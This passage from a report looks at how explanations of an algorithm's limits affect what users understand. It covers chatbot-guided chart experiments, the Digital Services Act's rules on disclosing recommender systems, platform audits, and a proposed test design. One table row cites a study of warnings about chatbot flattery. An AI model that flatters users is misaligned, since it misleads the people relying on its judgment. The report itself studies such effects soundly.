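| Chatbot that explained the chart's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also showed a suitable chart | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Participants in the first row had a note describing what the chart communicated and still usually read more into it, so a caption may not be enough to solve the problem. Explaining the limits helped considerably, and showing people where to find the answer helped further, much as the markers did in the election experiments.

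Accuracy on the four answerable questions also rose, from 67.6% to about 80% with either chatbot for the bar chart, and by 13.4 percentage points with the full chatbot for the curves. So people's improvement on the other questions did not come just from becoming more cautious and answering "cannot tell" to everything, which would have lowered their accuracy on the answerable ones. The study's overall scores are harder to use, because the reported figure for people who had only the bar chart and note is 49.3%, whereas weighting the two kinds of question by number gives about 44%.

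Practice may account for some of the improvement, because people with a chatbot spent six or seven minutes questioning it. But practice cannot easily explain the gap between the two chatbots, which people used for similar lengths of time. The experiment had no group whose chatbot showed a suitable chart without explaining the first chart's limits, so the evidence that both steps are necessary comes partly from nine interviews. The researchers also wrote the descriptions of limits with the interviewees' mistakes in mind, then tested for similar mistakes. A company would have to do the same research on its own users' mistakes before writing such descriptions.

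Even with the full chatbot, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. They took the test straight afterwards, so nobody knows how much they would have remembered a week later.

Companies may also be reluctant to explain limits because doing so can make a product look worse. People who learned only what the bar chart could not show rated the same chart as less detailed than people who had just the note did. Showing them a suitable chart as well removed this effect.

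### What European law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms that use recommender systems to state the "main parameters" in their terms and conditions, "in plain and intelligible language". Platforms must list the most significant criteria for what gets suggested, give the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have for changing the parameters. The law firm Freshfields notes that the duty to put this in the terms does not cover search engines or every parameter.

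This requirement covers the data and part of the question the system computes an answer to. A platform does not have to state how reliable its recommendations are or what they fail to measure. A video site could comply without telling anyone that a recommended video may be false.

The law does not define "main parameters", and the definition a platform chooses affects what a user can learn. According to Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, TikTok defines them as "broad categories of signals that inform recommender systems", which describes the data the system uses. Fabbri (2026), in *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, explains that Instagram's audit report counts the main events the system predicts, such as a user taking some action, along with the signals behind each prediction. Learning that Instagram ranks posts by the chance that a user will take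 particular actions would bring that user much closer to knowing what question the system computes an answer to.

Neither Instagram nor TikTok fully explains in its terms how its recommenders work. Reviglio and Fabbri, in *Navigating the Digital Services Act*, found that Instagram's terms link to a set of "system cards" and TikTok's to its help centre, and they suspect that this may breach Article 27. Users who follow the links find a lot of detail. Fabbri counted 442 signals across Instagram's ten recommenders and 170 for TikTok. YouTube reports more than 80 billion parameters, which it groups into 12 areas. But Fabbri found that Instagram's cards do not explain how much weight each signal carries. One of Facebook's cards, on notifications, appeared blank until an update in March 2025.

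There is very little evidence that users read this information. Fabbri writes that people do not often read terms and conditions, but gives no figures. Fabbri also writes that researchers still need to establish whether explanations help users exercise their rights. Verfassungsblog (2023) warned that useful information might achieve little if platforms hid it in their terms, and *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (2023) doubted that a few vague sentences there would educate anyone. In *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025), social media users said they wanted short, non-technical explanations alongside the recommendations themselves, but most had not yet seen one.

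The law's annual audits could have supplied better evidence. Ernst & Young passed Instagram and YouTube on every part of Article 27. KPMG failed TikTok on two parts because it considered the platform's controls insufficient. Yet Fabbri found that the three platforms' controls differed only slightly. X's auditors cut back their planned tests because they lacked experts.

The auditors reviewed documents, screens and, in some cases, code. The Knight-Georgetown Institute asks whether they looked at any of the user testing that platforms routinely do on design changes. An auditor can check that a page avoids jargon without asking users what it means, but plain wording doesn't ensure that users understand it. Only about half of British search users could correctly explain Google's one-word "sponsored" label.

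### Trust, understanding and decisions

A label can succeed by lowering users' trust in the output, helping them better understand what it means, or improving their decisions. Each can happen without the others, and most studies measure only one or two.

| | Trust in the system | Understanding of scope | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues: ranking alerts | Not tested | More people noticed the bias | Rankings shifted fewer votes |
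| Ibrahim and colleagues: flattery warnings | Fell slightly | Not tested, though the chatbot seemed slightly less objective | No clear change in plans to make amends |
| Xuan and colleagues: chatbot guidance | Not tested | Improved considerably | Not tested |

Lowering trust helps only if people had too much of it. The Google-style banner that warned about unknown sources reduced trust in accurate results, which left users worse off. Someone can also trust a film site's 4.2 rating less and still believe it is the general public's average rating.

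Better decisions do not require understanding either. Alternating the election pages would have protected people who never thought about how search engines rank results. But it would have protected them only on that site and for that kind of question, whereas someone who understands what a ranking measures can use that knowledge elsewhere. There was also no correct vote in those experiments, so "better" means only that the alerts made people less susceptible to the ranking.

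Researchers can also measure what users believe a system is. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that the way a chatbot is first described to people can change what they think it is capable of. In a follow-up with 604 people, the researchers measured reliance separately, by checking how often participants' answers to factual questions matched the chatbot's. A match does not show how the participant thought the chatbot had produced its answer.

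### Asking people what the output means

The "cannot tell" questions from the chart experiment could test almost any scope label. For the film site's predicted 4.2, researchers could show one group the bare number, another the full label, and a third a general warning that ratings may be inaccurate. Each person would first explain in their own words what the number meant, before seeing any suggested answers. They would then judge statements such as these as true, false or impossible to tell from the number:

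- The site expects you to rate this film at about 4 stars. (True)
- Every visitor to the site sees the same number for this film. (False)
- Critics thought the film was well made. (Impossible to tell)
- The film's account of historical events is accurate. (Impossible to tell)

The bare number does not contain enough information to settle the first two statements, so that group's answers would show what people assume when nobody tells them. For the two groups with added wording, the researchers would mark each answer according to what that wording supports. They would also need a score that does not reward blanket caution:

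understanding = share of unanswerable statements marked "cannot tell" − share of answerable statements marked "cannot tell"

Somebody who always or never chooses "cannot tell" scores 0, and a perfect score is 1. To compare the full label with a warning fairly, the researchers could add a sentence to the warning saying that the number is a prediction for this viewer. Suppose people who saw the warning then chose "cannot tell" for 80% of the unanswerable statements and 60% of the answerable ones, while people who saw the full label did so for 70% and 10%. The warning would look better on the unanswerable statements alone, but it would score 0.2 and the label 0.6.

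People can define a number correctly and still be swayed by it. To test this, the researchers could show some participants a prediction of 4.2 and others 3.1 for the same film, play everyone the same clip, and ask how well made the film is. A small difference between the groups might be reasonable, since a prediction is weak evidence of general opinion. If the label worked, the difference should be smaller among people who saw it than among those who saw only the number. Repeating the questions a week later, with a different film and no label, would show whether people had learned what such a number means or had only relied on the label.
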